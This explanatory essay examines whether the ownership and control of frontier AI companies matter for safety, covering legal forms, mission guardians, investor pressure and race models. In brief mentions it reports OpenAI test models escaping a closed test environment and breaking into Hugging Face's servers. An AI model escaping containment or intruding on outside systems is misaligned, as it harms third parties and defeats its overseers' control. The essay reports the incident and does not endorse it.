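# Does it matter for frontier AI safety who owns and controls the companies?

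## What is the dispute, and who controls the leading AI companies?

Frontier AI companies build artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet; and several others in the United States and China. Their ownership and control differ. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust picks most of Anthropic's. At Meta, which owns Facebook, one founder can outvote all the other shareholders combined. People who study AI or work on it disagree about whether these differences affect safety. Safety here means avoiding serious harm from AI models, whether people misuse them or the models act in ways their makers did not intend.

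Suppose a company has finished training a new model. Tests have gone reasonably well so far, but the safety team wants another month because a few results look odd and some tests take weeks to run. Customers are waiting, and a competitor will probably announce something similar soon. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in May 2024 that a company gains a clear economic advantage from "time in the market" with the best model, while more time for testing makes the safety researchers more confident that a launch would be safe.

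Companies make similar choices well before release, such as how closely to supervise a model during testing and how soon to resume after something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes about two months of such decisions by OpenAI's staff in its account of the episode.

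### The two positions

One position is that it matters a great deal who makes these choices and whom that person has to please. If a model causes a disaster, most of the harm falls on people outside the company, so a company that looks only at its own profits will take too much risk. Regulators often know less than the companies do, so the company's own decision may be the last real check. The directors determine what sort of person makes that decision, because they hire and fire the chief executive. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) trace the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic to both companies' fear that an exclusive focus on profit would lead developers to make unsafe choices.

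The other position is that fights over equity and board seats matter little compared with the course of the technology. Several companies have similar methods, similar chips and staff who move between them, so a company that holds back loses its place without removing the danger. They also all need enormous sums of money, whoever sits on their boards. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, and about $70.7 billion of these commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. And if nobody knows how to make a model safe, even a well-meaning board cannot do it. In its strong form, this position is technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a path that particular people and institutions barely alter.

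### Three claims inside one word

The two sides often talk past each other, because "it matters who controls the company" can mean at least three things:

1. Structure changes what a company decides. Under different owners or a different controlling body, the same company with the same model in front of it would have chosen otherwise.
2. That decision changes what happens in the industry. It affects which models people get, when they get them or how safe they are, and not merely which company sells them.
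3. The effect is large compared with technical progress in making models safe.

These claims need different evidence, and a person can accept that structure changes a company's decisions while denying that it changes the outcome for the industry. For example, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has a board committee called the Safety and Security Committee that can require safety measures and halt a model's release. Not For Private Gain reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay. If both delays happened and an ordinary company would have gone ahead, the structure changed two decisions. But according to the replacement argument, little changes when one company holds back, because rivals soon do what it would have done. If a rival was two weeks behind with a comparable model, a one-month delay would have postponed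 the arrival of such a model by only two weeks and given the rival two weeks of sales before OpenAI's release. If several rivals were close behind, the delay would gain almost no time. OpenAI has not published when the two requests came or what prompted them, so outsiders cannot check whether a rival filled the gap.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein come close to holding this combination of views. They see some reason to believe that the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic could strike a better balance between raising capital and developing AI responsibly. But they also write that caution at those two companies does nothing to reduce the risk to society if competitors such as Google and Microsoft race ahead. That is probably too strong, since even a two-week delay has some value, and a cautious company's own customers get a better-tested model. They therefore want governments to favor companies with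 protective structures, through lighter regulation or public contracts, and in the extreme case to let only such companies develop AI. If governments went that far, a rival without such a structure could no longer step in, so the strength of the replacement argument depends partly on law.

A person might accept both of these claims and still think the effect is minor. A reliable, published method for detecting deception by models could lower the risk at every company, which a delay at a single company can't do. But it is hard to compare the effect of such research with the effect of who controls a company, because the research needs staff and computing power, and whoever controls the company decides how much of each it gets.

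### Ownership, control and legal form

Ownership is the right to a share of a company's profits and value, and control is the power to choose its directors or decide what it does. Investors in a typical startup get both. They insist on seats on the board, as Fan and Nguyen describe in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), and through the board they can hire and fire senior managers, approve budgets and push for a sale. But corporate governance, the set of rules and bodies that settle who decides in a company and to whom they answer, can also separate ownership from control. After Anthropic first sold shares to the public, in its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, by Zinner's account, and neither had a vote on general matters. Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into more shares, which would raise its stake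 to 23.8%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The extra shares would entitle Amazon to more of the profit but still give it no vote on general matters. Investors without votes may have other ways to influence a company. Several of Anthropic's shareholders also supply it with chips or computing capacity, under contracts that give them rights if, for instance, rent goes unpaid. Zinner notes that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

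Directors, whoever chose them, owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where, McDonnell and Rozenshtein explain, the prevailing norm is that returns to shareholders come first when profit and safety conflict. But under the business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors make carefully and in good faith, so a board that wanted an extra month of testing could usually defend it as protecting the company's reputation. The duty can also apply to directors in companies with unusual structures. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors. Israel told Time in 2024 that those directors, too, owe fiduciary obligations to the stockholders.

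A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. It may earn a surplus but must spend it on its stated purpose, and its board usually chooses its own successors. The board is therefore free from investors, but few people can hold it to account. Nonprofits also have trouble raising large sums because they cannot sell shares. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its growth. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the for-profit company's directors. It also held about $167 billion in equity and share rights in the company at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Although the foundation has no shareholders to enrich, its wealth rises and falls with the company's commercial success.

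A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a PBC, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The directors' duty is weaker than it sounds, because members of the public cannot sue if they think the directors have struck the balance badly. Israel called the form "a flexibility, not a mandate" in the interview with Time. It protects directors who choose safety over profit but does little to make them do so. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that a company can treat the public purpose as a pretext. Anthropic largely concedes the point in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, where it explains that it created the trust because the PBC form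 makes directors accountable only to stockholders.

OpenAI's for-profit company has been a PBC since October 2025, on stricter terms. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, attached conditions to the change. One condition is that on safety and security issues, the directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders", according to Delaware's announcement, quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Directors of two companies with the same legal form can therefore have quite different duties.

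Founders who keep control after selling most of a company usually do so through shares with unequal votes. Mark Zuckerberg's special shares in Meta carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one, so in 2025 he held about 61% of the votes with about 13% of the company. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Across all industries, the proportion was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

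All of these rules determine who chooses the people in charge. A safety framework applies more directly to decisions about a model. It is a company's published rules for testing a model's dangers and deciding whether to develop or release it. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This meant that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework therefore required stronger safeguards.

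At OpenAI, an internal group of staff assesses the risks and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee decides whether the safeguards are good enough, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The Safety and Security Committee, which is outside the company's management, can step in. Anthropic's line of authority is less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's IPO documents that would send the release of a dangerous model to the board. So the safety team's request for another month might never reach the people whom the trust or the Foundation appointed.

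### Who holds control in December 2026

The table below shows who formally controls seven companies. Its last column lists any mission guardian, meaning a person or body without a profit motive that can override investors for the sake of the company's mission.

| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board | Largest economic owners | Mission guardian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director | Microsoft, about 27% (March 2026); OpenAI Foundation, 26% (October 2025); SoftBank, about 13% (November 2026) | OpenAI Foundation, with its Safety and Security Committee |
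| Anthropic | Delaware PBC with publicly traded shares | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; a general vote, in which the founders hold 50.1%, elects three | Amazon, 14.6%; Google, 13.4%; the seven founders together, roughly 10% | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary public company | Alphabet's shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes | Large fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock; the two founders | None |
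| Meta | Ordinary public company | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes | Zuckerberg, about 13%; large fund managers | None |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary for-profit company | SpaceX's shareholders; Elon Musk holds most of the votes | Musk | None |
| Microsoft | Ordinary public company | Shareholders, with one vote per share | Vanguard and BlackRock, for the funds they manage | None |
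| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company | Liang Wenfeng, the founder, as majority owner | Liang, about 84% (early 2025) | None |

The available figures for OpenAI's ownership come from different dates, so they cannot be added together. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the Foundation at 26%, Microsoft at about 27%, and staff and other investors at 47% at the restructuring in October 2025. Om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft still held about 27% in March 2026. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, has since invested another $30 billion, and its stake was about 13% in November, according to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). New investment of that size dilutes earlier holders, so the Foundation may now own less than 26%. Its power to appoint directors comes from special voting rights and does not depend on the size of its stake.

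The voting figures for Alphabet and Meta date from 2025, and Meta's may have changed since. According to a headline that ran beside Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026), Meta created a new class of stock after Zuckerberg told directors of a possible move out of California. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, stopped being a separate company in February 2026, when Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it. It had started as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024.

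Founders hold the deciding votes at four of the seven companies: Alphabet, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. A founder with that much power can put safety ahead of profit, or profit ahead of safety, and no other shareholder can prevent it. Microsoft is the closest to a conventional company, where dispersed shareholders elect the board. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have a mission guardian. OpenAI's is its Foundation, and nine of the eleven members of the Foundation's board also sit on the board of the for-profit company it oversees, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, by another group of critics. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

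Some companies in the table also own stakes in their rivals. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, which competes with Google DeepMind. Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, was among the companies that bought Anthropic stock in a private sale alongside the IPO. Both therefore profit when a competitor does well, though neither can elect that competitor's directors.

Comparing the two companies that have a mission guardian with the five that do not gives only weak evidence of whether structure affects conduct, because seven companies are a small sample and the two groups differed from the start. People who already worried about the dangers of AI founded both OpenAI and Anthropic and designed the structures because of that worry. If either company proves more careful than Meta or xAI, the cause may be the founders' convictions, which might have led to the same decisions under an ordinary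 board. Decisions on which a controlling body and a company's managers disagreed are better evidence, because in those cases the structure could change the outcome.

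## Why might ownership and control change a safety decision?

Economists call the harm that a company's decisions do to outsiders an externality. The weight that harm gets in a decision about a risky model depends on who makes the decision.

An imaginary company can release a model now or test it for another month. Releasing it now earns an extra $2 billion but causes $10 billion of expected harm, for example through a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The company would bear 5% of that harm, or $0.5 billion, through lawsuits and lost customers, and outsiders would bear the other $9.5 billion. A board that cares only about profit releases the model, even though this leaves the world as a whole $8 billion worse off in expectation. Another board might give harm to outsiders a weight w, from 0 if it ignores their losses to 1 if it treats them like the company's own. That board holds the model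 back if 0.5 + 9.5w is greater than 2, so it only needs to value outsiders' losses at about 16 cents on the dollar.

The weight affects the decision only if the expected harm is between $2 billion and $40 billion. Below that range, even a board with a w of 1 would release the model. Above it, even a board that cared only about profit would wait, because the company's 5% share of the harm would exceed the $2 billion gain. The upper limit is probably higher for the worst disasters, since a company cannot lose more than it has and would therefore bear much less than 5% of the harm.

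Ownership and control affect w through elections, dismissals, pay and lawsuits. Whoever elects the directors chooses the people who set w, and whoever can dismiss the directors can punish them for setting it too high. An employee paid in shares who holds 0.01% of the invented company gains $200,000 from the early release and bears only $50,000 of the harm as an owner. People with a right to sue can challenge the decision in court afterwards. In most companies those people are shareholders, who are more likely to complain about lost profit than about danger to strangers.

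### What a public benefit corporation changes

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), the legal form of both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company, may openly set w above zero without arguing that caution will eventually increase profits. The law requires them to balance profit against other interests but doesn't prescribe the weights. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Both a w of 0.05 and a w of 1 could meet that standard.

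Stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A group of safety-minded investors could therefore buy $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's stock and sue the directors. They would still have to show that the decision was uninformed, conflicted or irrational. They would get little evidence from the reporting the statute requires, which is one report to stockholders every two years on how the company has promoted its public benefit.

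*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes the first written ruling on PBC directors' duties, issued on July 29, 2026. MPower Financing, a lender, was short of cash, and a committee of independent directors accepted a deal that would raise two existing investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, alleging that the committee had not looked hard enough for better terms. When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, they must seek the best price for stockholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this rule does not bind PBC directors, and he dismissed the case.

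Greco and Guarnera (2026) report in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that Cook left open whether courts might review such sales more strictly by asking whether the directors struck a reasonable balance. The plaintiffs had complained only about money, so the court did not have to decide what happens when directors neglect the public.

The ruling means that a PBC's board could sell the company to a lower bidder with a better safety record. The PBC form adds less for ordinary release decisions, because the business judgment rule already protects cautious directors at other corporations. Gad Weiss points out in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that venture capitalists rarely sue founders anyway, because a reputation for doing so would lose them future deals. Investors who want more safety can also negotiate a contractual veto. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines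 to watch* (2026) suggested that the PBC form could lead some investors to discount Anthropic's stock.

### Amoral drift

Directors who start with a high w, the weight they put on harm to others, may not keep it. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, call the tendency of public companies to stop caring about the harm they do "amoral drift". In their model, a founder chooses a "clean" company over a more profitable "dirty" one if her weight on the harm exceeds the extra profit divided by the damage. The same rule gives the invented AI company a threshold of 0.16, which is its extra profit after paying its own share of the harm ($1.5 billion) divided by the damage to others ($9.5 billion).

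Hart and Zingales imagine a company that can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution damage. Shareholders would vote to stay clean if they count each dollar of damage as more than five-sixths of a dollar of profit. But suppose a bidder who plans to pollute offers them $120 for the company, and announces that anyone who refuses will have to sell later for $110. Each shareholder owns too little to affect the outcome, so refusing would lose them money without preventing the pollution. They all sell, and the bidder pays $120 for a company that will make $150. A benevolent bidder can't reverse this, because buying the dirty company would cost $150 and running it cleanly would bring in only $100.

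Hart and Zingales acknowledge that takeovers of this kind are now difficult in the United States, because courts have restricted such offers and companies have adopted defenses that in effect force a bidder to win a shareholder vote. They would be harder still at most frontier AI companies, where founders or mission guardians hold the deciding votes. Hart and Zingales think some drift persists anyway because directors and fund managers wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximize profit. They cite Martin Shkreli, who invoked such a duty when his company raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold. In their view, he could have declined to raise the price without fear of a lawsuit. Hart and Zingales (2022) also observe in *The New Corporate Governance* that some shareholders now press companies to take actions that may reduce market value.

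*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the theory to AI start-ups and finds that the main threat comes from staff and suppliers who own equity, whom it calls "superstakeholders". Because start-ups lack cash, they pay these people partly in shares. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can do little except sell, but essential staff and suppliers can bring the company to a halt.

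Employees usually have some reason to fear a reckless strategy, because they could lose their jobs. But skilled AI developers could find another job quickly, and they had a great deal to gain. A share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft both invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, and Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would leave the company's work "effectively paralyzed".

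The chapter suggests that pressure from staff and Microsoft explains why OpenAI's board reversed its dismissal of Altman in 2023, though it acknowledges that this is speculation. The staff's shares gave them a financial motive to press for his return, but this may not have been decisive, since they may also have been loyal to Altman or thought the board was wrong.

If equity is the problem, a company could change how it pays people. One proposal in the chapter is to give staff more shares if the company meets safety goals over, say, three years. But somebody would have to measure safety, and a danger might appear only after the shares had paid out. Another proposal is to issue low-interest debt that turns into stock if the founders abandon the mission. The company could use the money to pay staff and suppliers in cash, and the new stock would dilute the holdings of the people who had pushed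 to abandon the mission. But few investors want to buy such debt.

### How funding, partners and founders wear a structure down

Weiss is skeptical of what he calls "aligned structuring", meaning arrangements that give control to people without a financial stake or limit what investors can earn. Formal control may not be worth much to someone who depends on other people's money. Venture capitalists typically invest in stages, so a start-up that has nearly run out of cash has to listen to them. It can look for other investors, but they may take the first investor's refusal to invest more as a bad sign.

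He illustrates this with a guardian who wants only what is best for society. A start-up could add a safety feature that raises its product's value to society by 10. Its only investor threatens to cut off funding, which would close the company, unless it releases the product immediately without the feature.

| Product's value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | What the guardian does without the threat | What the guardian does under the threat | Loss to society from the threat |
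| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| -15 | -5 | Refuses to release it | Refuses to release it | 0 |
| -5 | 5 | Adds the feature and releases it | Lets the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Adds the feature and releases it | Releases it without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the guardian gives in for good reason, because a worse product is better than none. Only a guardian who would rather close the company than accept an avoidable risk could ignore the threat, and that guardian would also deprive society of useful products. The example assumes that the investor would rather lose its stake than wait, and that no other investor steps in. A large company has more choice of investors, but one with tens of billions of dollars due within a year, as Anthropic has, still can't risk alarming everyone who might lend to it or buy its shares.

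Big technology companies have further leverage because they supply computing power and data as well as money. Deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023, according to figures Weiss cites. Many of these investors care more about early access to technology or sales of their own cloud services than about returns on their shares. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial aims ahead of strategic ones. Founders have leverage because they can threaten to leave, and if investors backed the company because of its founder, that threat can be as serious as an investor's threat to stop funding it.

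Profit caps, which OpenAI used until its restructuring in 2025, do little to restrain an investor who makes money in other ways. They can also give investors a reason to oppose safety measures. Weiss imagines two people who each own half of a company worth $100 million. A new safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million. An owner with no cap gains $2.5 million on average and supports the feature. An owner whose payout is capped at $50 million gains nothing from the good outcome and loses $2.5 million on average, so has a financial reason to oppose it.

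A guardian who resists all this pressure can still be wrong. Weiss distinguishes conflicts of interest, which independent directors reduce, from incompetence, which they may make worse because they know less about the technology than the founders do. In the invented company, a board with a w of 1 would release the model if it mistakenly put the expected harm at $1 billion. Weiss thinks a founder who wants to make money may sometimes judge a technical danger better than a disinterested outsider. That argument is weaker for risks that depend on how a product affects society, because a founder's technical knowledge helps less there.

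### Too little or too much

The main concern in Weiss and the Harvard Law Review chapter is that guardians will do too little, because they need capital and staff that other people control. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, accept that danger but argue that guardians may also do too much. They describe guardians as "agents without principals". Investors cannot dismiss them, and the company can't design pay that rewards them for achieving a mission as open-ended as benefiting humanity. Guardians might therefore harm both investors and their own mission. Fried and Reiter believe this happened at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman.

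In the invented example, guardians do too little if they act as if w were close to zero, whatever they privately believe. They could do too much by using a w above 1. A board with a w of 3, for instance, would give up $2 billion of profit to avoid $1 billion of expected harm. They could also do too much by choosing a sensible weight but acting on it clumsily. A board that blocks a release and then loses its researchers to a less careful rival may give up the profit without reducing the harm.

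The courts offer little protection against directors or trustees who do too little about safety. At a nonprofit, usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of duty. According to the Harvard Law Review chapter, which describes what Anthropic's legal advisers have disclosed, the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can sue its trustees. Stockholders might well sue trustees who cost them money, but they would be unlikely to sue trustees for allowing the release of a dangerous product that is profitable.

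Anthropic's stockholders also have what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", which lets a large enough majority of them remove the guardians. This makes the guardians less likely to do too much and more likely to do too little. Public evidence is skewed toward the first error, because a guardian who overreaches tends to start a public fight, while one who gives in quietly goes unnoticed. Two famous conflicts therefore show that overreach is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens.

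### Can the profit motive favor safety?

The profit motive can also favor safety. Anthropic's founders believed that safety and commercial success go together, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Weiss notes that an unsafe product can draw bad publicity, lawsuits and regulatory attention, and drive away customers and talented staff. He expects this to hurt start-ups more than big technology companies, which can absorb the losses.

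In the invented example, the profit-seeking board would wait if the company bore more than 20% of the harm instead of 5%. A liability law that raised the company's share this much would lead to the same decision as a more public-spirited board, whoever owned the company. Some liability already exists. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI faces several wrongful-death lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence.

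Those cases involve identifiable victims and a known product. If a criminal uses a model to help plan a cyberattack, it is much harder to show what the model contributed or to make its developer pay. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't leak their data or delete their files, but they have less reason to pay for one that protects strangers. The profit motive therefore gives companies the least reason to prevent the large, diffuse harms that worried the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

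Competition further weakens the financial reason to wait. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the market or fear of regulation may make safety profitable, but a race between companies can distort the calculation. Suppose a month's delay would let a rival permanently take some of the invented company's customers, raising the value of an early release from $2 billion to $5 billion. The profit-seeking board would then wait only if the company bore more than half of the harm. If the company's share were still 5%, a board would need a w of about 0.47 to wait, roughly three times as high as before.

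## Would AI take the same course whoever controlled the companies?

If competition can triple the weight a board must give to outsiders before it will wait, a fiercer race might leave almost no board willing to wait. People who think control is secondary usually argue this way. They accept that a trust or a founder picks the person who decides, but they think rivals, investors and the state of the science leave that person very little choice.

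### The case for a fixed path

Mechanize, a start-up that wants AI to automate people's jobs, holds the strongest version of this view. Its essay *The future of AI is already written* (2025) describes the course of civilization as "predetermined by hard physical constraints" and unavoidable economic pressures. Mechanize has a commercial reason to want people to believe this, since they are less likely to blame a company for automation they think was coming anyway. But the idea is much older than the company, and there is serious evidence for it.

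Some of the evidence comes from *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), in which William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Once the ingredients of an invention exist, somebody usually combines them. Frontier AI companies share many of their ingredients, so if Anthropic's founders had never left OpenAI, somebody else would probably have trained a model much like Claude before long.

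Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a capability will arrive, but weaker evidence about how. A list of simultaneous inventions leaves out inventions that only one person thought of and ideas that nobody pursued. A delay or change of order that looks trivial to a historian can also matter a great deal to the people alive at the time. Physicists would probably have discovered nuclear fission around 1940 whoever ran their laboratories, but it mattered enormously which government had a bomb in 1945.

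A more modest argument assumes only that the companies have competitors, not that AI follows a fixed path. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?*: "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others." They also blame capital, citing an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Investors have bet that money on rapid development. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies likewise wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

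Rosenbacke and colleagues insist that this "is not a story about the people". If they are right, replacing the people will not help much. But their own remedy does concern people, because it would give a named person inside each company and an outside supervisor each the authority to stop a project.

### When competition forces a choice

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that determinists and their critics can both be right, at different scales. A technology's path can look almost inevitable over a century and across many countries, while a historian who studies one laboratory for one year sees arguments, accidents and personal choices.

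Dafoe attributes the course of technology to military and economic competition. Groups can organize themselves and use technology however they like, but those that choose badly lose wars or markets, and the survivors copy whatever worked, even if no individual wants the result. In his account, competition drives this process rather than the technology itself, so the course is less fixed when competition is weaker. For example, Japan neglected firearms for about two centuries while its rulers kept foreign rivals at a distance, then rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

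Competition therefore forces a company's choice when the alternative would put it at a large disadvantage, rivals are close enough to exploit that, and they would do so before anyone could organize a common rule. A frontier AI company that refused to use AI in its own research would fall behind within months, but one that spent slightly more on checking its test environments would not, so it is free to do so. A company with another source of income also has more freedom than one that depends on nervous lenders. Alphabet can pay for AI out of its advertising business, which gives its controlling founders more freedom to be careful or careless than Anthropic's trustees have.

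Most decisions about safety concern a few weeks or months at a single company. Dafoe's argument allows the most choice at that scale, so the question is how far competition limits that choice.

### A race in numbers

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams are trying to build the first transformative AI. Each has a skill level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

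A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity. A team with an e of 0 does not mind which team wins safely, while one with an e of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Team A has a skill of 0.9, Team B has a skill of 0.6, both have an enmity of 0.8, and both know all of this. If A took every precaution, B would choose a safety level just under 0.7 and win, because that would give it a payoff of nearly 0.7, compared with 0.2 if A won. A therefore has to cut its precautions until B no longer gains by undercutting it.

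That happens when A's safety level is 0.375. To win, B would have to lower its safety level below 0.075, which would give it a payoff of less than 0.075. If B lets A win, its payoff is 0.2 × 0.375, which is also 0.075. B therefore has no reason to overtake, and A wins with a 62.5% chance of disaster. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is the gap in skill divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

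| Gap in skill | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |

The numbers show how much depends on e, which describes what the people in charge want, though they are not forecasts. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give every team the same enmity. If A's and B's differ, only B's matters, because A cuts its precautions only to stop B from overtaking. Even a well-meaning board that did not mind who won would settle for 0.375 if it ran A, since B would otherwise win with even less care. But if B's enmity fell to 0.3, A could take every precaution, however hostile A's own leaders were.

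The model supports part of the determinist case, because better people at the leading company may be unable to act on their intentions. But it contradicts the conclusion that control is irrelevant, since different people at the second-place company would change the outcome completely.

Adding teams usually increases the danger, because the two most skilled teams are then likely to be closer in skill. If skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.8, the average chance of disaster is about 59% with two teams, 69% with three and 79% with five. But when enmity is low and each team knows only its own skill, an extra team can reduce the danger slightly, because the best of three teams tends to be more skilled than the best of two and can take more care.

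In the model, knowing more about capability can also increase the risk. Two teams that knew nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, would run a 37.5% risk, compared with an average of 59% for two fully informed teams. A team that can see a rival close behind knows exactly how much it has to cut precautions to stay ahead. The model doesn't include inspectors who check a rival's precautions, and information about precautions might well reassure everyone.

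Several of the model's assumptions do not fit the industry:

- There is one finish line and one winner. In reality companies release model after model, and several of them sell successful products at the same time. Losing one round is rarely fatal.
- Only the winner can cause a disaster. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers were still in testing, and a company in fifth place could have a similar accident.
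- Precautions cost nothing except speed. A leader with no rival would therefore always take every precaution, whoever controlled it. Real precautions also cost money, so a profit-seeking leader might skimp even with nobody behind it.
- Precautions always slow a team down. Some of them also make a product more reliable and easier to sell.
- The teams choose once and cannot make agreements. Companies that meet again and again can reward each other's restraint, and a government can impose a minimum level of safety on all of them.

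Most of these corrections weaken the pressure to cut corners. The second increases the danger, and the third gives whoever controls the leading company more influence than they have in the model.

### How much do rivals replace?

On the replacement argument, rivals supply a fraction r of what one company withholds, so the net effect of withholding is 1 − r times the gross effect. In the invented company from the previous section, waiting a month cost $2 billion and prevented $10 billion of expected harm. If r were 0.9, waiting would prevent only $1 billion, and even a board that counted outsiders' losses in full (w = 1) would release the model. At any r above 0.8, a board would release it whether w was 0 or 1.

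For a release, r depends on the length of the delay and the size of the lead. If a company is three months ahead and waits one month, it delays the first release of such a model by the full month, so r is 0. If it waits a year, a rival releases one after three months, so r is 0.75. A delay by a company that is not in the lead doesn't change when such models first appear. The replacement argument is therefore strong against long pauses and pauses by followers, but weak against short delays by the leader.

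Leads are short, however. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American company stopped for two years and Chinese developers continued at the same speed, they would catch up after 6 to 12 months, and r would be between 0.5 and 0.75. It would be lower if Chinese developers depend on learning from American releases.

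r can also exceed 1. Suppose a company withholds a model and 80% of the harmful use moves to a rival's model, which is 1.5 times as dangerous because its safeguards are weaker. Then r is 1.2, and withholding the model has increased the harm by a fifth. This is the best argument for a careful company to keep competing, but it is also a convenient one, since any company can tell itself that its rivals are worse.

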